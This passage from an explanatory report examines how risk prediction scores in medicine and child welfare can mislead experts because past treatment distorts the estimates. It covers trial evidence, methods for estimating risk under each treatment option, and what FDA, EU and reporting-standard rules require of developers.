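All six measures fell, but none of them significantly by itself at the usual 5% level. The researchers had chosen the measures in advance but not the way of combining them, so the result for the index deserves some caution. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, though one was only marginally significant. The researchers detected no effect on later reports to the agency or on removals.

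For 11% of the children in the group with access, the workers tried to see a score but the system was temporarily unavailable. This provided a useful, unplanned check, and those children did about as well as the comparison group.

Workers who had the score didn't carry out more investigations, and they didn't investigate children with high scores more often. This makes some sense, because the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the past year, and another visit might have added little. Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers were thinking about how much a visit would help as well as how much danger the child was in.

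But the workers did choose different families when they had the score. Among children they decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 lower with the score (marginally significant). Since the agency didn't investigate these children, the most likely explanation is that workers had become better at recognising which children were safe. Among the children they did investigate, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% to about 11%.

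The teams' notes hint at what had changed. Workers who had the score were more likely to mention siblings, custody and what was new in the family's situation. The score summarised the family's history but left out the current allegation, so it may have saved workers time on old records and let them concentrate on the new report. Seeing any score may also have reminded them to think about the family's history. The trial can't show which explanation is right.

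Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers who had the score did better than they would have by following a rule to investigate the highest-scoring children. No group in the trial followed such a rule, which would have been illegal, so the estimate rests on further assumptions, but it fits the complement argument well.

The same workers handled both groups, so one case could have affected another. The researchers kept each household in its original group if someone reported it again, and checked whether children without a score did worse on days when more of the other families had one. They found no sign of this, or of workers learning from the score over time, but the checks were too imprecise to rule out either effect.

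### An accurate score that doctors ignored

ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports a very different result from an emergency department in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. Doctors saw RISKINDEX, a score that predicts death within 31 days from blood tests, age and sex, for about half of the 1,303 patients. The score had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' own impressions.

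Yet the score changed the treatment plan for only one of 644 patients, and 45 patients died in each group. The score differed from what the doctors expected for about half of patients (higher for 26.6% and lower for 24.6%), so agreement with their expectations doesn't fully explain why it changed so little. The doctors saw the score only after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan, which may have been too late to matter. They may also not have known how to act on it, since a high risk of death doesn't indicate what to do.

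Like other predictions of this kind, RISKINDEX may give low risk estimates to patients like those whom hospital treatment saved. The doctors in its trial hardly used the estimates, so the equal numbers of deaths don't show that doctors can allow for this problem. The absence of reported harm is also weak evidence that the score would be safe in a hospital whose doctors acted on it. The trial of the college advising programme found a benefit, but its design doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm's warnings from that of the rest of the programme.

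### Predictions that start a conversation

Some hospitals use predictions of death to prompt doctors to ask patients what care they would want. This seems safer than using them to choose a treatment, because the conversation doesn't itself change how long a patient lives, though it can lead to decisions that do.

Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026), in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, looked back at how hospital doctors had responded to alerts about patients at high risk of death. When a doctor agreed with the alert, staff were much more likely to record a conversation about the goals of care, refer the patient to palliative care, or change the patient's resuscitation instructions. This wasn't a randomised trial, and doctors probably agreed more often when the patient was visibly dying, so the alert may not have caused all of the difference.

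A patient who declines resuscitation may be glad of the choice even if it means dying sooner. But if the prediction was too pessimistic, the patient based that choice on a wrong number, and counting conversations wouldn't reveal this. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, mentions a randomised trial of such prompts that also followed what happened at the end of patients' lives, which is a better test. Researchers would still need to know whether patients got the care they wanted, since more deaths or fewer treatments could be good or bad.

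### What a good average can hide

Experts who did better with a model may have done so without correcting any distorted estimates. In Taiwan, physicians could help patients with high scores without noticing that other patients' scores were too low. In Colorado, workers may have benefited mostly from a convenient summary of old records.

A trial can also show a benefit on average even if the model harmed some patients. In a hypothetical trial with 8,000 patients in each group, 80 in each have both asthma and pneumonia. Without the model, all 80 go to intensive care and four die. Doctors who see the model's low estimates send all 80 home, and 16 die. If the model also prevents 68 deaths among the other patients, there are 56 fewer deaths overall, a fall of 0.7 percentage points. This would look like a clear success, with the same difference as in the Taiwanese trial.

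Researchers who examined the asthma patients separately would probably notice the 12 extra deaths. But they would first have to think of checking asthma, and if they checked dozens of groups without a particular reason, some would appear to do badly by chance.

In the Colorado trial, workers who did not see the score investigated Black children with below-average scores more often than other children with similar scores, by about 60 percentage points. When workers saw the score, this gap almost disappeared, which may well have spared families an intrusive and unnecessary visit. But this also meant that workers did less because an estimate was low, and if frequent visits had helped to keep such children safe in the past, the low scores could be misleading. Grimon and Mills found no detectable increase in harm among these children, but the trial, though fairly large, included only 170 Black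 children in total, too few to rule one out.

None of the medical trials tested a model for the Pittsburgh researchers' purpose of finding patients who could safely receive less care. To test that use, researchers would ideally randomise hospitals and plan in advance to examine patients with low estimated risk whom doctors had usually treated intensively. They would need to count how often doctors with the model withheld that treatment, and how many of those patients died.

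## Would a separate estimate for each treatment option solve the problem?

A doctor who sees a 7.5% risk for a patient with asthma has to work out what the risk would be without intensive care. Developers could do that work in advance and show two numbers, the patient's risk with intensive care and the risk without it. Statisticians call this *prediction under interventions*. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, define the quantity to be estimated as

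*R<sup>a</sup>(τ | X) = Pr(T<sup>a</sup> < τ | X)*

Here *X* is the information about the person that the model uses, *a* is a treatment strategy such as "never start statins", and *T<sup>a</sup>* is the time at which the person would have the outcome under that strategy. The formula gives the chance that this happens before time τ, for example within ten years. An ordinary prognostic model uses the same formula with *T<sup>a</sup>* replaced by *T*, the time of the outcome under whatever treatment the person happened to get. Nobody can observe *T<sup>a</sup>* for a person who followed a different strategy.

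Balcarcel and colleagues consider trials the ideal source for separate estimates for each treatment option, because patients are assigned to treatments at random. But trials are often small and short and exclude many kinds of patient, so developers mostly use routine records.

### Weighting the records

In an invented example, 200 pneumonia patients have the same values for all of a model's inputs. Breathing rate is not an input, but it is in the records, and doctors used it to decide whom to send to intensive care.

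| | Breathing fast | Breathing normally |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Sent to intensive care | 80, of whom 16 died | 20, of whom 1 died |
| Not sent | 20, of whom 8 died | 80, of whom 8 died |

In total, 17 of the 100 patients in intensive care died, compared with 16 of the other 100. Intensive care looks useless, although it halved the risk in both columns. The comparison is unfair because doctors sent the sicker patients to intensive care.

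*Inverse probability weighting* corrects this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. The developer first estimates each patient's chance of getting the treatment they got, then weights the patient by one divided by that chance. Fast-breathing patients had a 20% chance of staying out of intensive care, so each of the 20 who stayed out counts as five, and together they stand for all 100 fast-breathing patients, with 40 deaths. Normally breathing patients had an 80% chance of staying out, so each of the 80 who did counts as 1.25, and together they stand for 100 patients, with 10 deaths. The estimated untreated risk is therefore 50 deaths in 200, or 25%.

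Repeating the same steps for the patients in intensive care gives 20 deaths among the fast-breathing patients and 5 among the others, a risk of 12.5% with treatment. A model that ignored treatment would give a risk of 16.5% for all 200.

Real patients differ in far more than breathing rate, so developers use a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of being treated. They then train one prognostic model on the weighted records of treated people and another on those of untreated people.

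### What the records must contain

This works only under three conditions. One is that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. If nobody had recorded breathing rate, every patient would seem to have had a 50% chance of intensive care, every weight would be two, and the estimates would go back to 16% without intensive care and 17% with it.

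Doctors must also have used every option for some patients of each kind, a condition called *positivity*. If they had sent all 100 fast-breathing patients to intensive care, there would be no one left to weight more heavily. If they had sent 99, the one remaining patient would count as 100, and the estimated untreated risk for the whole group would be 55% if that patient died and 5% if the patient lived. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, argue that positivity is often reasonable to assume, because people consult a model about uncertain cases and usually handle the obvious ones another way. But the Pittsburgh pneumonia records don't meet the condition at all. They cover only hospital patients, so no weighting could have produced an estimate of the risk of death at home.

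Finally, each treatment must be defined well enough that the result recorded for a person who had it is the result one would expect from choosing it. This condition is called *consistency*. If "intensive care" meant a night of monitoring in one hospital and a ventilator in another, the estimate would describe a mixture of the two, which no single patient would get.

Even when all three hold, the treatment may change how staff record the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed data from a programme of extra care for high-risk patients, in which the cost of care was used to measure medical need. Among people without high medical need, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those outside the programme and 64% of those in it, probably because closer supervision led to more spending. A model trained on cost would make the programme look worse for patients than it was, however carefully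 the developer had weighted the records. Guerdan and colleagues propose a correction, but the developer has to know the error rates under each treatment or make further assumptions to estimate them.

### Borrowing the effect from trials

A less demanding approach estimates the baseline risk from routine records and takes the effect of treatment from trials. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) found only 13 suitable papers published by the end of 2019. Three of them used treatment effects estimated elsewhere, and the other ten estimated everything from observational data.

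In their statin study, Xu and colleagues borrowed the effect of treatment from trials. They split each person's follow-up at the date the person started statins and set the rate of cardiovascular disease after that date to be 25% lower, the reduction found in trials. They estimated the rest of the model from the records. Leaving the statin term out of a new patient's prediction then gives the risk without statins.

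The developer no longer has to estimate the drug's effect from people whom doctors chose to treat. But the developer has to assume that the trial result holds for the people in the records, as Sperrin and colleagues pointed out in their commentary on the study. Xu and colleagues also applied the same 25% to everyone, however long they had taken statins, and treated the figure as exact.

Over repeated visits, such a model can count part of a treatment's benefit twice, as described earlier. Sperrin and colleagues (2026) removed this double counting with a revised model that ranked patients as well as the original. They also built a model that handles several treatments at once through their effects on risk factors. This second model requires knowing which factors cause which, and its first version had worse calibration. A later version reduced the average calibration error from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage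 points.

### The PREDICT breast cancer tool

The best-known tool of this kind is PREDICT, which helps patients and doctors choose treatment for early breast cancer. (It is unrelated to the New Zealand cardiovascular model of the same name.) The user enters facts such as the patient's age, the size and grade of the tumour and the number of lymph nodes with cancer. The tool estimates the risk of death with and without options such as chemotherapy and hormone therapy. Its developers took the proportional effects of these treatments from large combined analyses of trials.

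*PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* (Lundgren, Frediksson and colleagues, 2026) tests the two versions of PREDICT on Swedish women diagnosed between 2008 and 2019. Follow-up was long enough to check the five-year predictions for 1,883 women and the ten-year predictions for 726. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and observed risk of death from any cause, in percentage points.

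| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All women, 5 years | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| All women, 10 years | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Cancer in the lymph nodes, 10 years | 16.0 | 7.9 |
| HER2-positive tumours, 10 years | 19.8 | 9.8 |

Nearly all of this error was overestimation. The two versions ranked the women about equally well, with an AUC of about 0.81 at five years and 0.67 at ten, so the improvement was in calibration. Version 3.0 is clearly better, but its error of almost ten points for HER2-positive tumours, which carry a protein that drives growth, is still large.

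Lundgren and colleagues suggest several causes. The original developers used records of women diagnosed between 1999 and 2003, only 2% of whom were under 35. The trials behind the treatment effects are also old, so the tool may underestimate the benefit of newer drugs, which high-risk patients are most likely to receive. A borrowed effect can therefore go out of date even if the original trials were excellent.

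These errors can change decisions. Lundgren and colleagues mention a benefit of 3 percentage points as a threshold for offering drug treatment after surgery. Suppose chemotherapy cuts the risk of death by a quarter. A woman whose true risk is 10% would have a benefit of 2.5 points, which is below the threshold. If the tool estimates her risk at 15%, her predicted benefit is 3.75 points, and she may have chemotherapy that she would otherwise have declined.

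The Swedish study also did not test the tool's estimates of treatment benefit. It compared each woman's outcome with the prediction for the treatments she had actually received, so it could not show how she would have done with a different treatment. Suppose chemotherapy lowers a group's risk from 30% to 15%, but a tool estimates 20% without it and 15% with it. If every woman in the group had chemotherapy, the tool would seem perfectly calibrated even though it estimated only a third of the true benefit.

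### Predicting as if nobody had surgery

The *g-formula* does not require a treatment effect estimated in a trial. In *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate each man's risk of prostate cancer metastasis (spread to other parts of the body) within five years if nobody had his prostate removed. Of the 710 men in their Italian records, 302 had the operation within six months of diagnosis.

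For each month of the five years, the researchers estimated how a man's chances of metastasis and of death from another cause depended on his characteristics and on whether he had had surgery. They created 7,090 simulated patients, ten for each man in the analysis, and used the monthly chances to simulate five years for each patient without surgery. They then refitted an existing prognostic model to the simulated results.

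The new model differed little from one that ignored treatment. On the simulated patients, their AUCs were 0.84 and 0.83. When the researchers sorted the men into risk bands, mostly 5 points wide, 11.6% changed band (7.1% moved up and 4.5% moved down). One reason is that the records held only weak evidence that surgery prevents metastasis. Surgery reduced the rate by an estimated 36%, but the confidence interval ran from a 68% reduction to a 29% increase because only 48 men had a metastasis.

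After adjustment for age, other illnesses and social deprivation, men who had surgery died of causes other than prostate cancer at a rate 61% lower than men who did not. In the simulation without surgery, such deaths rose from about 12% to 15%. Removing a man's prostate is very unlikely to protect him from heart disease. Zugna and colleagues think that surgeons had chosen men who were healthier in ways the records did not capture.

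This error is easy to spot because the supposed effect makes no medical sense. The same selection may also have distorted the estimates for metastasis, where an error would be harder to notice because readers expect surgery to help. The two errors are also connected, since a simulated man who dies of heart disease in the second year can't develop a metastasis in the fourth.

The men who did not have surgery had radiotherapy, hormones, regular monitoring or palliative care, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish the reasons for radiotherapy. Their "no surgery" estimate is therefore the risk under a mixture of the other treatments that Turin's doctors used about 15 years ago, rather than the risk without treatment.

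### Checking a prediction against outcomes nobody saw

Researchers can check an ordinary prediction by comparing it with what happened, but to check a prediction of untreated risk, they need to know what would have happened to treated people without the treatment. According to Keogh and van Geloven, none of the 13 papers in the scoping review had assessed how well its predictions performed.

Checking a model's predictions only against people who followed the strategy in question can make an accurate model look wrong. In the example of the 200 pneumonia patients, a perfect model would predict an average untreated risk of 25%. But only 16% of the patients who stayed out of intensive care died, so the model would seem to overestimate risk badly.

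Keogh and van Geloven instead apply the weights to the test data as well. They predict everyone's outcome under one strategy, such as "never treated", and follow each person until they depart from it, for instance by starting treatment. They give extra weight to the remaining people who resemble those no longer followed, and compare the weighted outcomes with the predictions. In the example, this raises the 16% to 25%, and the perfect model passes the test.

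In simulations where the conditions held, this approach gave the right answer, even when the researchers had deliberately made a model inaccurate. When they broke one of the conditions, the results were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than the results from the shortcut.

They also tried the method on the records of 43,190 Americans who joined the waiting list for a liver transplant. The average predicted three-year risk of death, or of removal from the list because of worsening health, was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Both were close to the weighted results. The model ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant (AUC 0.78) but little better than chance by their risk after one (0.55). Someone allocating a liver could therefore use the model mainly to judge how badly each patient needs one.

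However, the researchers built the model on 70% of these records and tested it on the other 30%. If surgeons chose patients for reasons the registry does not record, those reasons would be missing from both parts. In the pneumonia example, when breathing rate is left out, the training and test data both give an untreated risk of 16%, so a model that is 9 points too low passes the test.

Sperrin and colleagues suggest a more independent check, using data from a time or place where few people had the treatment, though such patients may differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues instead calculated when each statin user would have become ill without the drug. In the simplest case, a year on statins counts as nine months without them, so if someone starts statins in year four and has a heart attack four years later, in year eight, the calculation moves the heart attack to year seven. This check assumes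 that the 25% effect is correct.

Checking how often a model's suggestions match what doctors did is a much weaker test, because a model that had only learned the old treatment policy would score highly. *Beyond static risk scores*, which describes a model that simulates patients before surgery, reports 76.2% agreement among patients who did well and correctly adds that this does not estimate any benefit.

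### Assumptions made openly or silently

The critics object that nobody can verify the main assumption. In the psychiatry exchange described earlier, Seyedsalehi and colleagues note that some reasons for treatment may be unknown, and that the data may lack some of the known ones. Treatments that change over time are even harder to handle. If doctors raise a dose when symptoms get worse, and the dose then affects the symptoms, the developer needs repeated measurements of both, which many datasets don't have. The methods also require statistical expertise.

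Sperrin and colleagues reply that people already use ordinary models as if they gave causal predictions, and that discouraging this is unlikely to help. A doctor who withholds treatment because a predicted risk is low implicitly assumes that past treatment hardly affected that risk, which is false in the asthma example.

This is a good argument for stating the assumptions, but it doesn't show that the resulting estimate will be more accurate. In simulations by Groenwold and colleagues, accounting for treatment helped when the records were complete but could make predictions worse when an important characteristic was missing. Whether it improves the estimate depends on how much of the earlier doctors' reasoning is in the records. Sperrin and colleagues sensibly recommend estimating the treatment effect both from trials and from the records. If the two estimates disagree, at least one set of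 assumptions is wrong.

Newer technology doesn't remove the difficulty. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) reviews AI systems that simulate how a patient would change under different sequences of treatment. It warns that a difference between two simulated futures may come from how doctors chose treatments in the past, and recommends presenting the results as comparisons for clinicians to review. According to *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, most available models for autoimmune diseases of the brain and spinal cord do not attempt such comparisons. That review recommends prospective tests before anyone uses a model to choose an individual patient's treatment.

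### What is left for the expert

If the conditions hold, the expert's task becomes much easier. A doctor who sees a risk of 25% without intensive care and 12.5% with it no longer has to guess how many similar patients had the treatment or how well it worked. The doctor can also use information the model lacks. In the example, the doctor can see that a patient is breathing fast, and such patients have an untreated risk of 40%.

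Balcarcel and colleagues also expect such estimates to reduce the feedback loops in which a successful warning makes later patients look safe, because treating more people doesn't change the risk without treatment. But if doctors start treating everyone who gets a warning, new records will contain no untreated patients of that kind, and positivity will fail when the model is retrained.

If the conditions don't hold, the estimates will again be wrong in a way the expert can't see directly. Sometimes the error is large enough to notice. A doctor who knows from trials that intensive care helps would reject estimates of 16% without it and 17% with it. A smaller error is harder to notice. Suppose doctors had sent 60 of the fast-breathing patients and 40 of the others to intensive care, for the same reason as before, and nobody had recorded breathing rate. The estimates would then be 22% without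 intensive care and 14% with it. These look reasonable, but they show a benefit of 8 points when the true benefit is 12.5. A hospital that relied on them and reserved intensive care for patients who would gain at least 10 points would turn all of these patients away.

Labelling each estimate with a treatment option may even make matters worse. A careful doctor who sees "risk of death" has some reason to wonder what the estimate assumes about treatment, but has less reason to wonder when the label is "risk of death without intensive care", because it appears to state the assumption.

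Experts can do more about this before the model is built. A developer can ask them why they and their colleagues treat some patients and not others, then check whether the records contain each reason. If surgeons say they judge a man's fitness by how he walks into the room, no list of diagnoses will replace that judgement, so the estimates for surgery need evidence from trials. Seyedsalehi and colleagues likewise consider expert knowledge essential for making exchangeability plausible, though such knowledge can't guarantee it.

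### Using agreement among past experts

Another approach, most useful where weighting fails, is to treat past experts' decisions as evidence. If doctors sent nearly every asthma patient to intensive care, we can't estimate from the records how much risk those patients would have faced without it, but the doctors' agreement suggests that they thought the risk was high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues developed a method for learning from such agreement in their 2021 paper on expert consistency. Usually only one expert has decided each case, so the researchers can't compare opinions directly. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and pick out the cases where its confidence is at least 95%. They then check how much each prediction would change if one expert's past cases counted for more, and drop the cases where the prediction depends on only a few experts. For the cases that remain,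 they replace the recorded outcome with the experts' decision, and they train the final model on the resulting mix of outcomes and decisions.

They tested it on emergency department records with 20 simulated experts. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital, but the simulation also counted patients as needing priority if they were over 65 or in severe pain. A model trained only on admissions had an AUC of 0.796 for identifying those who needed priority. Adding the experts' agreement raised the AUC to about 0.86, even when the experts often made mistakes about other patients.

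In a harsher test, some or all of the simulated experts turned away women whatever their condition. When half of the experts did this, the method still did slightly better than the model trained on outcomes alone, because the experts disagreed about women and the method ignored those decisions. When all of the experts did it, the method treated their prejudice as expert knowledge, and the AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.602.

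The researchers also used 46,544 calls made to the Allegheny County hotline before the county had a risk score. A model trained to predict removal from home gave too little priority to families for whom social workers later confirmed a problem or offered services. Using the call workers' agreement in training improved this considerably, with little loss in predicting removals. This is encouraging, but confirming a problem and offering services are themselves social workers' decisions. If the whole agency misjudged some kind of family, the model could have scored well on this test by repeating the mistake.

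De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't show whether experts agree because they are right. They suggest checking whether the method sharply changes how often the model selects people from different groups. In the simulation where every expert turned women away, the gap between the selection rates for women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the less extreme simulations. The check could alert developers to prejudice against a group they think to examine. It would help less with a shared medical belief, such as undue pessimism about patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Both the doctors' decisions and the recorded deaths support that belief, and the researchers note that their method neither corrects nor worsens the problem.

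The output also needs careful labelling, because a score learned partly from deaths and partly from decisions is not a probability of dying, and a doctor can't compare it with a treatment threshold. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this problem. Their model gives no estimate for cases where past experts agreed, and the expert decides those cases. A hospital using it would never show the misleading 7.5% for asthma, and its doctors would presumably keep sending those patients to intensive care. But they would also keep withdrawing life support from any coma patients whom they had all wrongly considered hopeless.

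## Do current rules treat expert review as a sufficient safeguard?

Developers can estimate a separate risk for each treatment option, or withhold estimates that would mislead, but official rules rarely require either. In the United States, some prediction software is not regulated as a medical device, partly because a professional can review its recommendations. The European Union requires human oversight but also sets other requirements. Research standards mainly cover how well a model predicts and how fully its developers report their work.

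### Independent review in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised twice in January 2026, explains them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
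2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits and which inputs it needs. It also recommends that they describe how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how well the algorithm performed in validation studies. Doctors should be able to judge from this description whether the people in the data resemble their own patients, for example in disease, sex and ethnicity. The guidance is not binding, so developers may meet the criterion in another way.

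None of these recommendations mentions the treatment that people in the training data received. Developers also don't have to name the treatment conditions under which an estimate holds, or show that patients do better when doctors use the software. The FDA wants the software to point out relevant "knowns/unknowns", and past treatment is arguably an important unknown. But the FDA's examples are missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, so a developer could reasonably think the term covers only problems with the current patient's data.

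The guidance describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because doctors can't tell exactly which inputs it uses, whether the developers tested it on separate and varied cases, or which variables most influenced its recommendations. The developers could correct all three faults without revealing how doctors had treated the 100,000 patients.

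Data that closely resemble a doctor's patients can still be misleading. Van Geloven and colleagues describe models, built on records of heart patients, in which obese patients were less likely to die than others. One explanation is that obesity caused many of the obese patients' heart problems, while the other patients' problems more often had a more dangerous cause, such as a genetic one. A cardiologist would recognise these patients as typical but would be wrong to advise anyone to gain weight. Similarly, a hospital's own records represent its patients well but also reflect its past treatment policy.

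### Which risk scores the FDA regulates

In 2022 the FDA decided to regulate some risk-scoring tools as devices, as MedTech Dive reported at the time. Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options still fails the third criterion. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include these risk scores:

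| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

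Because automation bias is stronger when people have no time to consider other information, the FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion. This is sensible for errors that a doctor could find with more time, but a doctor with plenty of time may still miss the effect of past treatment.

Urgency is also a poor guide to how dangerous a distorted estimate is. The FDA still regulates sepsis alarms, which prompt doctors to do more. It does not regulate a long-term cardiovascular score, but if treatment drop-in has made that score too low, a doctor might use it to decide against statins. The lung transplant score is meant to help patients and doctors plan and decide together before the operation. But it predicts the risk of death after a transplant, and a patient choosing whether to have one also needs to know the risk without it.

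### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices. It also sets other requirements for these systems, such as risk management and data quality.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to come with clear instructions and to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to understand their output and use it appropriately. Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations properly, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

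These duties do not specifically require disclosing past treatment, naming treatment conditions or proving a benefit to patients, but they are broad enough that a regulator could ask for at least the first two. A doctor who mistakes the risk under current care for the risk without treatment has not properly understood the model's limitations.

Making people aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. A provider can warn doctors about relying too much on a score, but it doesn't control how much time they have to question it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the AI Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting where it is used cause the bias. They also expect the Act's awareness requirement to be difficult to enforce.

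None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in education and the courts
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices

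Systems already on the market before these dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old mortality score that never becomes subject to these duties, although medical device law would still apply.

The amendment also weakened the duty of organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff understand it well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. This makes it harder to justify relying on human oversight, which works only if the person overseeing the system knows what its estimates mean.

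### What research standards require

The American Joint Committee on Cancer, which publishes a widely used system for staging tumours, has a checklist for endorsing prognostic models. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, its twelfth item accepts models that leave out treatment, as well as models that include it without accounting for how doctors chose it. A model can therefore pass without giving the risk under a specific treatment. The checklist's validation steps test accuracy, not whether patients benefit when doctors use the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that even their lung cancer model, which led doctors to withhold useful radiotherapy, could satisfy every item.

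They also describe a check that a standards body could ask for without requiring a new trial. Suppose an existing trial randomly assigned half of 400 lung cancer patients to radiotherapy, and that half of each group had slow-growing tumours and half had fast-growing ones. With the survival rates from the earlier radiotherapy example, researchers could compare two policies by counting only patients whose random assignment happened to match each one:

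| Policy | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 of 100 treated patients survive | 50 of 100 treated patients survive | 60% |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 treated patients survive | 30 of 100 untreated patients survive | 50% |

This check would reveal the harm before any hospital adopted the model. However, it assumes doctors follow the policy exactly, so it can't show how well experts would do if they used the estimate as an aid and sometimes overruled it.

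TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline on how to report prediction studies, comes closest to requiring disclosure. Its checklist includes a description of any treatments people received and how the analysis handled them, if relevant. But developers decide what is relevant, and the details appear in a research paper that a doctor using the software may never read. The 2015 version also had an item on treatment, yet many of the Covid-19 papers discussed earlier did not mention later treatment.

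TRIPOD+AI does not require evidence that a model improves outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues add that developers don't have to report how predictions, and the treatment that follows them, might affect the model's later performance.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge a prediction study's quality, its risk of bias and whether it applies to their patients. It can't by itself make a developer disclose past treatment or run a trial.

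### A tool that lists its inputs

Suppose a tool shows a 7.5% risk of death within 30 days for a patient with pneumonia and asthma. In the past, doctors admitted 90% of similar patients, and admission lowered their risk from 30% to 5%. The developer has followed the FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion, and the doctor has time to read everything before deciding whether to send the patient home.

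| The doctor's question | What the tool and its label show |
|---|---|
| Which facts about my patient did the model use? | A full list, with any missing values |
| Do the patients in the data resemble mine? | Their ages, sexes, illnesses and hospitals |
| Did the predictions match what happened? | Yes, in a validation study |
| How many similar patients did doctors admit? | Nothing |
| How much did admission lower their risk? | Nothing |
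| What is my patient's risk at home? | Nothing |
| Do patients do better when doctors use the tool? | Nothing, unless the developer chose to run a trial |

The doctor could review all of this carefully, find no fault and send the patient home, where the risk of death is 30%. The research paper might help a little if it followed TRIPOD+AI. But if it reported only that doctors had admitted 60% of all patients, the doctor still would not know that they had admitted 90% of patients like this one.

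One more sentence on the screen would help: "This is the risk under usual care, in which doctors admitted 90% of similar patients." The doctor still would not know the patient's risk if sent home, but would have good reason not to treat the low estimate as evidence that the patient could go home.

### The case for extending the guidelines

Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to provide this kind of information, and propose adding a *prediction estimand* to guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI. A prediction estimand describes precisely what a prediction estimates, including whom it is for, when to use it, which outcome it predicts and what treatment it assumes. For example, a developer would state that a score gives the risk under current care and define that care. If the score is meant to guide a treatment decision, it should give the risk under a named option, such as not starting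 the treatment. Developers would also have to give this description to the model's users.

In an earlier response to TRIPOD+AI, van Amsterdam and others asked developers to report which treatments a model targets and how they expect treatment decisions to change. Reporting this information could expose some problems before anyone uses the model. For example, a developer who had to write "we expect doctors to send more asthma patients home" would probably ask whether that was safe.

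Balcarcel and colleagues want regulators to go further and monitor models after hospitals adopt them, because regulators normally approve a product on the assumption that it will stay the same. They suggest continuous audits and a requirement to recalibrate models periodically. But recalibration that ignores treatment could do harm, as in the earlier sepsis example. Balcarcel and colleagues recognise that models are difficult to update without adjusting for treatment, so a recalibration rule would also need to require records of how doctors responded.

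### The case against heavier demands

In the United States, the main objection to stricter rules has been that they hold back useful software. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, thought its conditions went beyond what the law required. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the head of the FDA presented the January 2026 revisions as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and notes that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. European lawmakers likewise justified the weaker training duty by citing the burden on smaller companies.

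There are also scientific reasons for caution. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that separate estimates for each treatment can be hard to compute quickly enough for bedside use. They think a model used only to assess risk may not need causal methods. Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that an ordinary model may be enough if researchers can cheaply test it in a trial that randomises groups of clinicians. A rule that required every developer to estimate untreated risk could also lead developers to report wrong estimates with confidence when the records omit the reasons for treatment.

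These are good reasons not to demand a trial or a causal model for every score, but much weaker reasons to leave out what treatment an estimate assumes, which takes only a sentence or two to state. A long label can overwhelm its readers, and the FDA advises developers to put the information that matters most to the decision first. If a doctor is considering withholding treatment, the treatment that similar patients received belongs near the top of the label.

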